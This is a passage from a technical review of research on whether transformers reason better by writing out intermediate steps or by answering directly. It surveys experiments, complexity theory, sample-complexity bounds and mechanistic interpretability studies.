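A model trained only on examples with chains came to depend on seeing them in its prompt. The largest model, with 12 layers, scored about 93 per cent on new rules when all the examples in the test prompt had chains, but about 18 per cent when none did, even though the researchers made it write a chain both times. When only a third of its training examples had chains, it scored about 78 per cent on prompts without them, roughly the same as a model trained entirely on direct answers and asked to answer directly.

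Chains in the prompt made models do worse on problems that needed more steps than those in training. Models trained on four-symbol chains did best on five-symbol problems when none of the prompt's examples had a chain, whether they then wrote out their reasoning or answered directly. This disadvantage shrank as the models got larger. No mixture of examples with and without chains was always best. Among eight-layer models trained on a range of problem sizes, the one with chains in a third of its examples did clearly better than the others, but the differences were small among 12-layer models.

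Longer inputs caused similar problems. With five input symbols instead of four, the best score was only about 38 per cent, and answering directly was often as accurate as writing a chain. Kothapalli and colleagues attribute this to models failing to write the right number of steps, much as Aoki and colleagues found with all-at-once output.

Pretraining seems to affect which method generalises better. The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 1,000 texts about a made-up way of transforming words. Before training, it could not solve any of these problems. Afterwards, it scored best when it wrote out its reasoning, even on problems with longer inputs or more steps. The small models may therefore have done better with direct answers on long problems because they were trained from scratch, although the tasks differ too.

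About 80 per cent of the Qwen model's correct answers came after two correct intermediate steps, but so did about 30 per cent of its wrong answers. The steps vary in importance because the rule may not use all of them to calculate the answer.

### Chains that lead to wrong answers

All the experiments above used correct chains, but Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, also trained models on incorrect ones. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model solve the same problem many times, then sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was right. They fine-tuned smaller models on the solutions with right answers, those with wrong answers, or solutions written by people.

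On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 29 per cent after training on human solutions, 38 per cent after training on correct model-written solutions and 40 per cent after training on wrong model-written ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 39, 58 and 59 per cent, in the same order. Each training set had only 594 solutions, and the scores are the best from each training run, so the one- and two-point leads for wrong solutions mean little, but the gaps of 9 to 20 points between human and model-written solutions are harder to dismiss.

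Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that model-written text is closer to what the smaller model would write, so the smaller model has less to learn about style. To test this, they had the large model reword the human solutions without changing the reasoning. On competition mathematics, rewording raised the small Gemma model's score from 17 to 20 per cent, and a 9-billion-parameter model's from 30 to 37, which was better than training on correct model-written solutions.

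Their other explanation is that a wrong answer doesn't make the whole chain wrong. In a sample of ten chains with wrong answers, six had only minor faults. In a sample of ten with right answers, four were fundamentally flawed, including one that counted some combinations twice and still reached the right total. The samples are tiny, but they show that the final answer can be a poor guide to a chain's quality.

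The researchers then asked the large model for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with solutions that reached the right answer. The small Gemma model's scores on competition mathematics were:

| Training solutions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Human-written | 17% |
| Model-written, right answers | 23% |
| Model-written, wrong answers | 19% |
| A quarter completely flawed | 18% |
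| Half completely flawed | 14% |
| Three-quarters completely flawed | 12% |
| All completely flawed | 8% |

Before any of this training, the model scored 12 per cent, or 17 per cent with four worked examples in the prompt. Training on completely flawed chains therefore made it worse than no training, even though the chains were written in a familiar style. Content also mattered on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model scored 34 to 38 per cent after training on chains with right answers and 16 to 21 per cent after training on chains with wrong answers.

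These experiments are better evidence about what makes good training text than about whether chains or direct answers generalise better, because none of them includes a model trained on answers alone or a test on deeper problems. A pretrained model may also be able to solve some of the problems already. If so, training on a few hundred solutions could mainly teach it how to present its work.

### Scrambled and borrowed chains

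In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided that complication by training models from scratch. They used iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems about invented quantities, such as the number of manatee organs in a salt marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is between 0 and 22. Each step of a chain defines one quantity from earlier ones, and a program can check whether the step uses the right quantities and its arithmetic is correct.

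The models had 124 million parameters and trained on problems with up to 15 arithmetic operations. Some learned from damaged chains. A *swapped* chain belongs to a different problem. A *shuffled* chain has the tokens of its opening sentences in random order and the remaining sentences unchanged. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training chain | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
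|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No chain | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered zero would score about 15 per cent, so the models with swapped chains or no chain had learned almost nothing that worked on the longest problems.

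The paper emphasises that models with swapped chains got 82 per cent of familiar problems right while writing about something unrelated. But models without any chain got 88 per cent, as the last row shows, so the swapped chains did not help. The average is high only because many of the problems are short. Matching the length of the swapped chain to the problem made no difference. As with Valle and Reid's dots, extra tokens did not help without relevant content.

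The shuffled chains show that relevant content can be useful without being readable. With the first 10 per cent of sentences shuffled, none of the model's chains passed the checker, but its answers were as good as those of the model with correct chains. The shuffled opening still contains the right names and numbers, which later steps may be able to use. The opening sentences also tend to be the least necessary, because they often just copy a number from the problem. Accuracy fell steeply as the shuffling extended to later sentences, which contain more of the calculation.

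This experiment also reverses the 2020 result. On problems longer than any in training, models with correct chains did far better than models with none, although they were small, trained from scratch and wrote each chain in one pass. An important difference between the experiments is how well the direct-answer models had learned the task. The no-proof kinship model did well on puzzles of the training sizes, so it had a method that might extend to longer ones. The direct-answer iGSM model had no such method, since it got only a quarter of the 15-operation problems right.

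Even when every training chain was correct, some correct answers came with invalid chains. The share of correct answers with an invalid chain rose from 0.5 per cent at 15 operations to 7.5 per cent at 20 and 31.6 per cent at 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid chains had no visible fault in their form or arithmetic, and only a comparison with the problem revealed the mistake. For example, a chain might use the wrong quantity in a sum but still reach the right answer because the wrong and right quantities happen to have the same value.

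Models trained on the shortest solutions almost never calculated anything unnecessary, but every training question asked about the quantity at the end of the whole calculation. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same text, the models included unneeded steps more often, and nearly all of those steps led towards the original target. The share of correct answers with unneeded steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent in the standard problems, and from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent in problems with more facts to ignore. The models still left out unneeded steps most of the time, but part of what looked like planning was a habit of working towards the usual end point.

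*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports a result that conflicts with the iGSM experiment, in which unrelated chains were no better than none. Its transformers were also trained from scratch, on reasoning steps and solutions that a formal solver can verify. Models trained on correct steps did much better than models trained on solutions alone. But models trained on steps unrelated to the problem performed about as well as those trained on correct steps, and generalised better to out-of-distribution tasks.

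The form of the answer could explain some of the difference. An iGSM answer is a single number, so without a relevant chain the model has to do the whole calculation before it writes anything useful. If the answer is a series of steps, the model can still work through the problem as it writes them, even after an irrelevant chain. That would explain why irrelevant chains do little harm, but not why they would beat correct chains on new tasks. Training on the same problems, once with one-token answers and once with written-out solutions, would test this.

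## What theory says about written steps

Each experiment so far compares a few kinds of chain on a few tasks. Theorists look for more general results by studying simplified models. Written steps clearly extend what a model can compute, and they can greatly reduce the number of examples it needs to learn a task. Whether the steps stay correct as the chain gets longer depends on the task and the training data.

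### What a single pass can compute

A model that answers directly does one round of work per layer, however long the question is. A wider model does more work in each round, but the number of rounds stays the same.

Theorists compare a transformer that answers directly to a circuit of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, provided the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. The gates are "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1. These circuits can, for example, sort lists and multiply long numbers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

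Transformers appear to need written steps for deduction from if–then rules in general. If every rule has one condition, like A→B, the question is whether a path of arrows leads from one letter to another. If rules can have several conditions, like "big, young people are quiet", the problem is a form of Horn-clause satisfiability. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list both among the problems that transformers can't solve in general without written steps.

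Rules with several conditions are harder, because the solver can't apply a rule until it has established every condition, and each condition may depend on other rules. The solver could combine rules before it knows which facts hold, but the combined rules gain conditions. For example, "A and B give C" and "C and D give E" combine into "A, B and D give E". After many combinations, there may be too many conditions to track. A fast parallel method for this problem would yield one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which few researchers think is possible.

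Merrill and Sabharwal show that the gain from a chain depends on how its length grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little more, and still not whether a path of arrows links two letters |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, such as tracking a position through a series of moves |
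| About n² | Whether a path of arrows links two letters |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, including deduction with several conditions per rule |

Li and colleagues use a simple construction to show why written steps add power. The model writes the output of one logic gate at each step. In the example above, it checks A and B and writes C. On the next pass, C is part of the input, so the model can combine it with D in its first layers and write E. By writing T tokens this way, the model can evaluate a circuit of T gates, even if every gate depends on the one before.

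The construction also suggests why a row of dots is a poor substitute for written steps. A dot is the same whatever the model has worked out, so it can't pass an intermediate result back to the first layer.

Very short chains add little because a wide enough network could try every possible version in parallel and keep the consistent one. A chain of ten binary tokens, for example, has only 1,024 versions. A chain of log₂ n binary tokens has n versions, which is manageable, but a chain of n binary tokens has 2ⁿ.

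Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, prove a similar result for evaluating arithmetic expressions. A model with five layers of fixed width can do this if it writes out its working, but a model that answers directly needs either more layers as expressions get longer or a width that grows faster than any polynomial in their length. They also trained models on arithmetic, linear equations and two other tasks. Three-layer models that wrote out their steps were almost perfect, while direct-answer models with up to five layers mostly scored below 60 per cent.

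Chains also give a model more labels to learn from, and these labels, rather than the extra computation, could explain these scores. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by training some models with *hints*. A hint model learns to output every intermediate result at some position in the question, but it never gets those results back as input. It therefore has the same labels as a chain-first model without the extra rounds of computation.

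One of their tasks was to combine a long series of rearrangements of five objects, which theorists believe fixed-depth models can't do in parallel. Only the chain-first models did this well. Accuracy without a chain was mostly about 20 per cent, no better than guessing among five options. On addition modulo 7, which can be done in parallel, shallow models with hints also did well at moderate lengths. The extra labels were therefore not enough when the task required many rounds of work. (Li and colleagues trained and tested their models at the same lengths, so these results don't measure length generalisation.)

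### Joining links in parallel

A direct-answer model doesn't necessarily need a separate layer for every inference step. Given eight arrows, it can join neighbouring pairs, then join the results:

```
given      A→B  B→C  C→D  D→E  E→F  F→G  G→H  H→I
round 1    A→C  B→D  C→E  D→F  E→G  F→H  G→I
round 2    A→E  B→F  C→G  D→H  E→I
round 3    A→I
```

All the joins in a round happen at once, and each round doubles the distance covered. A path of n links therefore takes about log₂ n rounds, which is three for 8 links, seven for 100 and ten for 1,000.

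In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that a transformer can follow a series of links through a text using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the number of links. The models they trained followed the same pattern and worked internally much like the construction in the proof. A shallow transformer that writes out its steps can't solve this task efficiently, because it gives up the ability to join many links at once. For this task, extra layers are therefore a better use of computation than written steps.

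Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate what this means for models of realistic size. They find that 32 layers are enough to decide whether two points are connected in a graph with up to 128 points, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion. Each doubling of the graph's size therefore takes two more layers. For tasks that a finite-state machine can do, 32 layers are enough for inputs of up to 107 symbols and 80 layers for about 440,000, so each doubling takes four more layers.

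These results make it hard to attribute failures on small logic problems to having too few layers. Maltoni and Ferrara's six-layer direct-answer model had to join at most five implications, which takes three rounds, yet it did little better than guessing on new problems. The 2020 kinship puzzles had at most ten facts. Four rounds could cover 16, so five layers might have been enough if the model could carry out each round in about one layer and represent all the partial relationships. The general constructions don't guarantee this, because they also need several extra layers whatever the problem's size. The theory therefore doesn't imply that either model had to fail, or that the kinship model had to write proofs to answer longer puzzles.

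### From a possible solution to a trained model

The claims about what direct-answer models can't do all rest on conjectures that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. Feng and colleagues assume that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits whose number of layers grows with log n and whose gates take at most two inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal's claims about paths of arrows and rules with several conditions depend on TC⁰ also differing from two larger classes, NL and P. Sanford and colleagues' claim that the number of layers must grow at all depends on the "one-versus-two-cycle" conjecture, that many computers with limited memory need about log N rounds of communication to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2.

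The theorems imply that a model with a fixed number of layers must eventually fail on a problem outside TC⁰ as inputs get longer, but not that it fails on inputs as short as those in the experiments.

The positive results show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The researchers choose the weights by hand so that each layer does a particular job, whereas training starts from random weights and makes small changes that improve the fit to the training examples. Many settings of the weights may fit those examples equally well, and training may reach one that uses a shortcut, as it did in the direct-answer models that counted letters. Training can also stall when the only label is a yes or no that depends on five steps, because getting two or three of them right may not improve the model's predictions.

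A proof that no suitable weights exist is more informative about training than a proof that they do, because it rules out success, whereas training may or may not find weights that exist.

This gap matters even more for length generalisation. Li and colleagues' theorem allows different weights for every input length, so it doesn't imply that a model trained on short problems can solve long ones. Feng and colleagues say their theory doesn't address generalisation, but one of their experiments does. A three-layer model trained on expressions with up to 15 operators still performed well on expressions with 16 to 18, which is encouraging but only a small extension.

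Training sometimes finds solutions close to what theory predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal found that the number of layers their models needed to learn certain finite-state tasks closely matched the number their theory required.

### How many examples each kind of training needs

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares the two kinds of training by the number of examples they need. In its setting, an unknown rule reads a string of 0s and 1s and adds one symbol. Applying the rule T times gives a chain of T symbols, and the last one is the answer. A chain-first learner sees the whole chain for each training question, while a direct-answer learner sees only the last symbol, which the paper calls end-to-end supervision. At test time, both must predict the last symbol for new questions.

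The number of examples depends on how varied the possible rules are. The usual measure is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign 0s and 1s in every possible pattern. Hanneke and colleagues assume that this number is finite for a single application of the rule. For a learner to have an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, their results give:

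```
chain-first:     examples needed  ≤  (c/ε) × (log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))
direct-answer:   examples needed  ≈  (d_T + log(1/δ)) / ε
```

The second line leaves out constant factors. The number c depends on the set of possible rules but not on T, so longer chains don't require more examples. An earlier bound by Joshi and colleagues grew with log T. The VC dimension after T applications of the rule, d_T, can grow in proportion to T but no faster, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that practically any growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some set of rules. As the number of steps grows, direct-answer training may therefore need far more examples or hardly any more, depending on the set of rules.

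One of their constructions shows how the gap can become so large. The rule contains a secret sequence. If the string so far matches the start of the sequence, the rule adds the next symbol of the sequence, and otherwise it adds 0. For a sequence that begins 00001011 and a chain of four steps, the training examples could be:

```
question    chain    answer
0           0001     1
00          0010     0
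000         0101     1
0000        1011     1
```

A learner that sees only the answers has to combine all four answers to find the second half of the sequence, 1011, while the chain for the last question reveals all of it. A single chain of T steps can contain as much information as T answers.

The comparison favours chains because it counts examples rather than symbols, and a chain contains T symbols while an answer contains one. But it also favours direct-answer training by letting the learner use any method and any amount of computation to predict the answer, whereas a real direct-answer transformer has to predict it in a single pass. The theorems therefore measure only how much information each kind of training data contains. They are consistent with Maltoni and Ferrara's finding that a small model learned from chains what a larger one didn't learn from far more answers.

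These results do not cover length generalisation, because training and testing use the same number of steps and draw questions from the same source. They also assume that each question has one correct answer, whereas a theorem may have many valid proofs. The result also does not extend to every set of rules. Without the assumption of a finite VC dimension, some rules are trivial to learn from answers alone when T is even and impossible to learn even from chains when T is odd.

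### When errors build up

The estimate for nine-step kinship proofs, which assumed independent errors, extends to any chain in which one mistake makes the answer wrong. If every step is right with probability p, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 0.99 per step, the chain's probability of success is 0.90 for 10 steps and 0.37 for 100. A 100-step chain would need an accuracy of about 0.999 per step to reach 0.90.

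Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Exposure bias can make a second mistake more likely after the first, so accuracy can fall faster than the formula predicts. Some mistakes, including some in the bracket puzzles, are harmless.

A model may also correct itself. If it goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step but, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.10 at each later step, its chance of being right settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91, within 100 steps. Even a modest ability to recover can therefore matter more than a small improvement in accuracy per step.

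Takanami and Pehlevan worked out when training on chains produces a stable procedure of this kind. Their task is linear regression, which means estimating the weights in a formula from examples. Each chain is a series of estimates produced by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the current estimate to reduce its error on the examples. A mistake in one estimate therefore shrinks over the following steps. The model trains on chains of K steps and then has to continue past K steps.

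Two quantities determine what happens. The *context ratio*, α, is the number of examples in each problem divided by the number of weights to estimate. The *chain budget*, φ, is the number of training problems times K − 1, divided by the number of weights. (The first step doesn't count because every chain starts from an estimate of zero, so that step can't teach the model how to use its current estimate.) For large problems and small adjustments per step, there are four regimes:

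| Regime | Condition | Error as the chain continues |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | φ is above both 1 and 1/α | Same as gradient descent |
| Bounded error | α < 1 and φ₊ < φ < 1/α | Stays within a limit |
| Exponential divergence | α < 1 and φ₋ < φ < φ₊ | Grows exponentially |
| Quadratic divergence | α < 1 and φ < φ₋, or α > 1 and φ < 1 | Grows as the square of the number of steps |

The thresholds φ₋ and φ₊ depend on α. As a rough example, suppose each problem has 100 weights. With 200 examples per problem, α is 2, so the model needs more than 100 training problems with two-step chains, or more than ten with 11-step chains. With 50 examples per problem, both requirements double. In the recovery regime, a model trained on chains as short as two steps can continue correctly for many more steps.

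The two kinds of divergence come from different faults. Along any one direction, the model multiplies its current estimate by a factor r and adds a fixed amount b taken from the examples. Starting from zero, the estimate after t steps is:

```
r = 1:    b × t
r > 1:    b × (rᵗ − 1) / (r − 1)
```

If r is 1, the model never cancels what it has already added, so its estimate drifts steadily and the squared error grows as t². Takanami and Pehlevan call this error accumulation. If r is greater than 1, the model magnifies its estimate at every step, which they call error amplification. If r is between −1 and 1, earlier errors fade, as they do in successful gradient descent. The error can also stay bounded when r is 1 or more if the examples add nothing in that direction.

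When α is below 1, adding training chains can make long chains worse before it makes them better. As the number of training chains grows, the model goes from quadratic to exponential divergence, then to bounded error and finally to recovery. With very few chains, the model adds nearly the same amount to its estimate at every step. With more, it starts using its current estimate, but incorrectly, and the errors compound. Takanami and Pehlevan saw the same rise and fall in error in experiments with more realistic forms of attention, although the boundary between the two kinds of divergence was less clear.

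The analysis is a counterexample to the idea that errors always build up, but it may not carry over to logic. An estimate can be slightly wrong and then improve, but a statement in a proof is either true or false, and later steps may depend on a false one. The model also receives only the problem and its latest estimate at each step, so its input never gets longer. This setup resembles the step-by-step methods of Tafjord and colleagues and of Aoki and colleagues more than a proof written in one pass, and it avoids the unfamiliar positions that may have hurt the 2020 kinship models.

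### Chains that provably extend to longer problems

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track a changing state by writing it down after every action. They also work out how far this skill extends beyond the training length, which depends on the kind of action.

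One kind of problem works like turning a dial with six positions, where only one turn takes the dial from position 2 to position 5. The other kind works like shuffling five cups with a ball under one of them. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 24 move the ball from the second position to the fifth, so you can't tell from the ball's movement which shuffle was used.

Both models learn to solve short problems. The dial model then generalises to problems of length dᶜ, where d is the greatest length the setting allows and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If d is 10,000 and c is one half, for example, that is 100 steps. The cups model generalises only to a fixed multiple of its training length. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. To write the next state, the model has to find its latest state and the next action in the text. In the dial task, its attention concentrates on these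 two items, but in the cups task, other actions draw some of it away, which does more harm as the text gets longer. Their experiments showed the same difference between the two kinds of task.

The cups model can go further by training on its own chains. At each stage, it solves problems of a length it can already handle, trains on those solutions and can then solve problems twice as long. Starting from four steps, five stages would take it to 128. The number of stages needed to reach length d grows only with log d.

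Tracking the state through arbitrary shuffles of five cups lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Huang and colleagues say they give the first proof that training can find a solution to such a problem, not just that one exists. The proof covers a simple kind of chain, in which the actions have a definite order and each step applies the next action to the latest state. Their model also has no position information, so it can't come to depend on the positions it saw in training. A kinship proof is harder to extend in both respects.

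## What happens inside models that answer without writing steps

Theory shows that a transformer can often fit several inference steps into one pass, but it doesn't show what a trained model does in that pass. Gontier and colleagues inferred from test scores alone that transformers have efficient internal strategies that are hard to interpret. Other researchers have since tested models that answer directly on problems generated in different ways, and have examined their activations, the lists of numbers that the layers compute.

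A direct-answer model with high scores could be doing one of three things. It may have learned a general procedure, such as deriving every fact it can, one round per layer, which would work on any problem of the same kind that needs no more rounds than the model has layers. It may have learned a procedure that only works up to a certain number of steps, even if the model has enough layers for more. Or it may rely on a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data. Testing the model on problems generated in the same way as the training problems can't distinguish these possibilities. When the problems are generated differently, a shortcut tends to fail even on short ones, while a procedure with a step limit fails only on long ones.

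### Shortcuts in randomly generated problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran such a test on BERT, an early pretrained transformer, in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. Each problem gives facts about Alice ("Alice is smart") and rules with one to three conditions ("if smart and cautious, then sad"). The task is to determine whether another adjective follows, which takes up to six steps.

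The researchers first showed that BERT has enough layers to solve problems of up to ten steps. They set its weights by hand so that one layer reads the problem and each later layer does one round of forward chaining. This version solved every such problem, so any failure of a trained BERT on them must come from the training.

They then generated training problems in two ways. The *rule-priority* method picks facts and rules at random and works out which adjectives follow. The *label-priority* method first labels each adjective true or false at random, then picks facts and rules that agree with those labels. If "smart" is true and "sad" is false, for example, it can't include the rule "if smart, then sad". Either method can produce any problem in the set, but with different frequencies. A model that had learned to deduce would do well on both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers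 by number of steps.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |

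Training on both kinds of examples together didn't solve the problem. The model was nearly perfect on both, but when the researchers changed the label-priority method slightly to allow more alternative proofs, its accuracy fell to 80 per cent at three steps and 55 per cent at six.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to statistical cues, which they consider unavoidable in logic problems. Adding a rule can never make a provable conclusion unprovable, so the answer is more often "yes" in problems with more rules. In the rule-priority data, "yes" was clearly more common once a problem had more than 40 rules. The researchers could remove this cue by resampling, but they argue that there are countless others and that removing them all at once would take too much computation.

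Some cues also differ between the two methods, which helps to explain why the models transferred badly. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured several of them in their own versions of the data. The number of times the queried item appears in a problem correlated with the answer "yes" at 0.43 under the rule-priority method, but at −0.07 under the label-priority method. The ratio of rules to facts correlated with "yes" at −0.14 and 0.44 respectively.

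Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT had not learned to reason. The label-priority model's results fit that conclusion well. Its accuracy fell to 67 per cent on one-step rule-priority problems, and it did better at six steps than at two, which a step-by-step procedure would be unlikely to produce. The rule-priority model seems different, since it still solved 96 per cent of three-step label-priority problems and failed mainly at five and six steps. It had not learned the general procedure either, but it may have learned one that handles about three steps and used cues for the rest.

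### Training a model to deduce without writing

Vompa and Tammet studied what a model needs in order to learn this kind of deduction properly. They trained small transformers from scratch on rule-priority problems with up to 30 items and six steps, then tested them on both kinds of problem with up to 12 steps. They count steps as the rounds of forward chaining needed to reach the conclusion or, if it doesn't follow, to derive everything that can be derived.

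They made three main changes to the training:

- *Paired problems.* Each problem gets a near-twin with the opposite answer and almost the same surface statistics. To make a "no" from a "yes", for instance, a program removes a rule that the proof needs and adds a useless rule with the same conclusion.
- *Bidirectional attention.* In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on earlier ones. If the rules come in the order C→D, A→B, B→C, the model processes C→D before it has any information about how to reach C. Vompa and Tammet let every token in the problem draw on every other.
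- *Corrective training.* Each training text contains the problem, the answer on its own and a chain that ends in the answer. The direct answer can't draw on the chain, or the chain on the direct answer, but the same weights have to produce both from the same reading of the problem.

Ordinary direct-answer training had depended heavily on cues. An eight-layer model with none of these changes scored 87.9 per cent on new rule-priority problems of up to six steps, but only 56.8 per cent on label-priority ones. When Vompa and Tammet removed the easy cues by adding the near-twins to its training data, the model learned almost nothing, and its score on the rule-priority problems fell to 55.7 per cent, little better than guessing.

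Corrective training helped most, raising direct-answer accuracy on label-priority problems of up to six steps by an average of 19 points, compared with 8 for bidirectional attention. The next table shows scores on label-priority problems for models with the other two changes. The last two columns come from the same models, which had corrective training and could either answer directly or write a chain.

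| Layers | Steps | Trained on answers only | Corrective: direct | Corrective: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | up to 6 | 65.6 | 85.7 | 97.4 |
| 16 | up to 6 | 53.9 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| 32 | up to 6 | 61.6 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| 128 | up to 6 | – | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| 8 | 7 to 12 | 53.9 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 7 to 12 | 50.4 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 7 to 12 | 51.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| 128 | 7 to 12 | – | 93.2 | 98.3 |

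Extra layers did not help without corrective training. The 16-layer model scored only 52 per cent even on rule-priority problems like those it had trained on, so it had not learned the task. A deeper model can represent everything a shallower one can, so the difficulty was in finding the right weights. As in the five-implication task, a yes-or-no answer was probably too weak a training signal. The exact scores may partly reflect luck, because four-layer models trained only on answers varied widely between random starts, and the paper gives a single figure for each deeper model.

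The direct scores in the corrective column are therefore odd evidence for direct answers, because the models answered without writing steps but had learned from chains. Among eight-layer models trained on only one kind of target, those trained on chains scored 93.2 per cent on problems of up to six steps and 76.2 per cent on problems of seven to 12. Those trained on direct answers scored 65.6 and 53.9 per cent.

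The scores beyond six steps also help to show whether a model learned a general procedure or a fixed-depth one. A 32-layer model got only 72 per cent of these deeper problems right, although it has far more than the 12 layers it would need to do one round of forward chaining per layer. It had apparently learned to use its layers for problems of the depths it had seen. Adding layers did help with deeper problems, but slowly.

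Vompa and Tammet conclude that greater depth still requires written steps, but one of their own tests is an exception. On rule-priority problems with up to 60 items and seven to 12 steps, the 128-layer model scored 88.9 per cent when it answered directly and 81.0 per cent when it wrote a chain. A chain in these experiments lists derived facts until it reaches the queried one or nothing new follows, so larger problems can require much longer chains than any in training. The 2020 kinship models may have had the same problem.

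The researchers also tried a transformer that applies a single layer eight times, which should encourage it to learn one reusable step. With a full layer, including the part that transforms each position separately, it scored 95.9 per cent on label-priority problems of up to six steps, compared with 89.1 per cent for eight separate layers. At seven to 12 steps, both designs scored 63.4 per cent. Reusing the layer helped with unfamiliar arrangements of rules but not with problems that needed more steps, perhaps because eight rounds are too few for many of them.

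### Whether silent inference is efficient

These results allow a rough check of the word "efficient" in the 2020 claim. A 24-layer model with corrective training, answering directly, scored 99.3 per cent on label-priority problems of up to six steps. An eight-layer model that wrote chains scored 97.4. Suppose a problem has 400 tokens and its chain has 50. The two models then compare as follows:

```
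                               direct, 24 layers    chain, 8 layers
layer runs in sequence         24                   8 × 51  = 408
token updates in total         24 × 400 = 9,600     8 × 450 = 3,600
```

(The second row assumes that the model stores what it has computed for earlier tokens, as is standard.) Answering directly takes far fewer stages, so it should be faster, but it requires more than twice as much computation in total. Whether that is efficient depends on whether time or computation is scarce. Training also takes longer, at about 12 hours for an eight-layer model and two weeks for a 128-layer one.

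### What probes and patching can show

Examining a model's activations gives more direct evidence of the kind of procedure it uses than test scores do. Researchers use three main methods, and each supports a different kind of conclusion.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. In the A→D problem, a researcher could train a probe on the activations after each layer to tell whether the model has established that A leads to C. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the activations contain that information in a form a simple classifier can read. But the information may have no effect on the model's output.

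*Activation patching* tests whether a component of the model affects its answer. The researcher runs the model on two problems with different answers, copies the component's activations from one run into the other, and measures how far the output shifts from one answer towards the other. A large shift shows that the component affects the answer, but not what its activations represent.

*Causal scrubbing* tests a specific hypothesis about what they represent. If a component really does nothing but record that A leads to C, its activations should be interchangeable between any two problems in which A leads to C, however much the problems differ otherwise. The researcher makes the swap and calculates how much of the model's performance survives:

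```
share recovered = (loss after swap − loss of random guess)
                  / (loss of intact model − loss of random guess)
```

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the right token. For example, if guessing has a loss of 2.77, the intact model 0.01 and the altered model 0.10, the altered model recovers a 0.97 share of the intact model's improvement over guessing. A high share is strong evidence for the hypothesis, although a different hypothesis that allows the same swaps would pass too.

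### A model that climbs a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, used probes and causal scrubbing to work out how a model finds the route from a tree's root to a target leaf. Maltoni and Ferrara took their task from this study. The model had six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and it wrote the whole route correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees.

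Since the first move depends on the whole route, most of the inference must take place before the model writes anything. Suppose the root is 4, the target is 9 and the links include 4→8, 8→2, 2→5 and 5→9. The model works backwards from the target, roughly one link per layer:

```
layer 1    store each link's start with its end; copy the target, 9
layer 2    find the link that ends in 9: add 5
layer 3    find the link that ends in 5: add 2
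layer 4    find the link that ends in 2: add 8
layer 5    find the link that ends in 8: add 4, the root
output     8
```

Brinkmann and colleagues checked layer 1 with probes. They used one to read a whole link, such as 5→9, from the activations at the position of the 9. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.11 before the layer and 1.00 after it. Another probe, used to read the target at the positions where the model writes its route, went from 0.03 to 1.00.

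The researchers tested the later layers with causal scrubbing. If layer 3 only finds the node two links above the target, swapping its output between two trees with the same node in that position should not affect the model's performance. Such swaps preserved close to 100 per cent of performance on routes of up to five links, the longest that five layers can trace.

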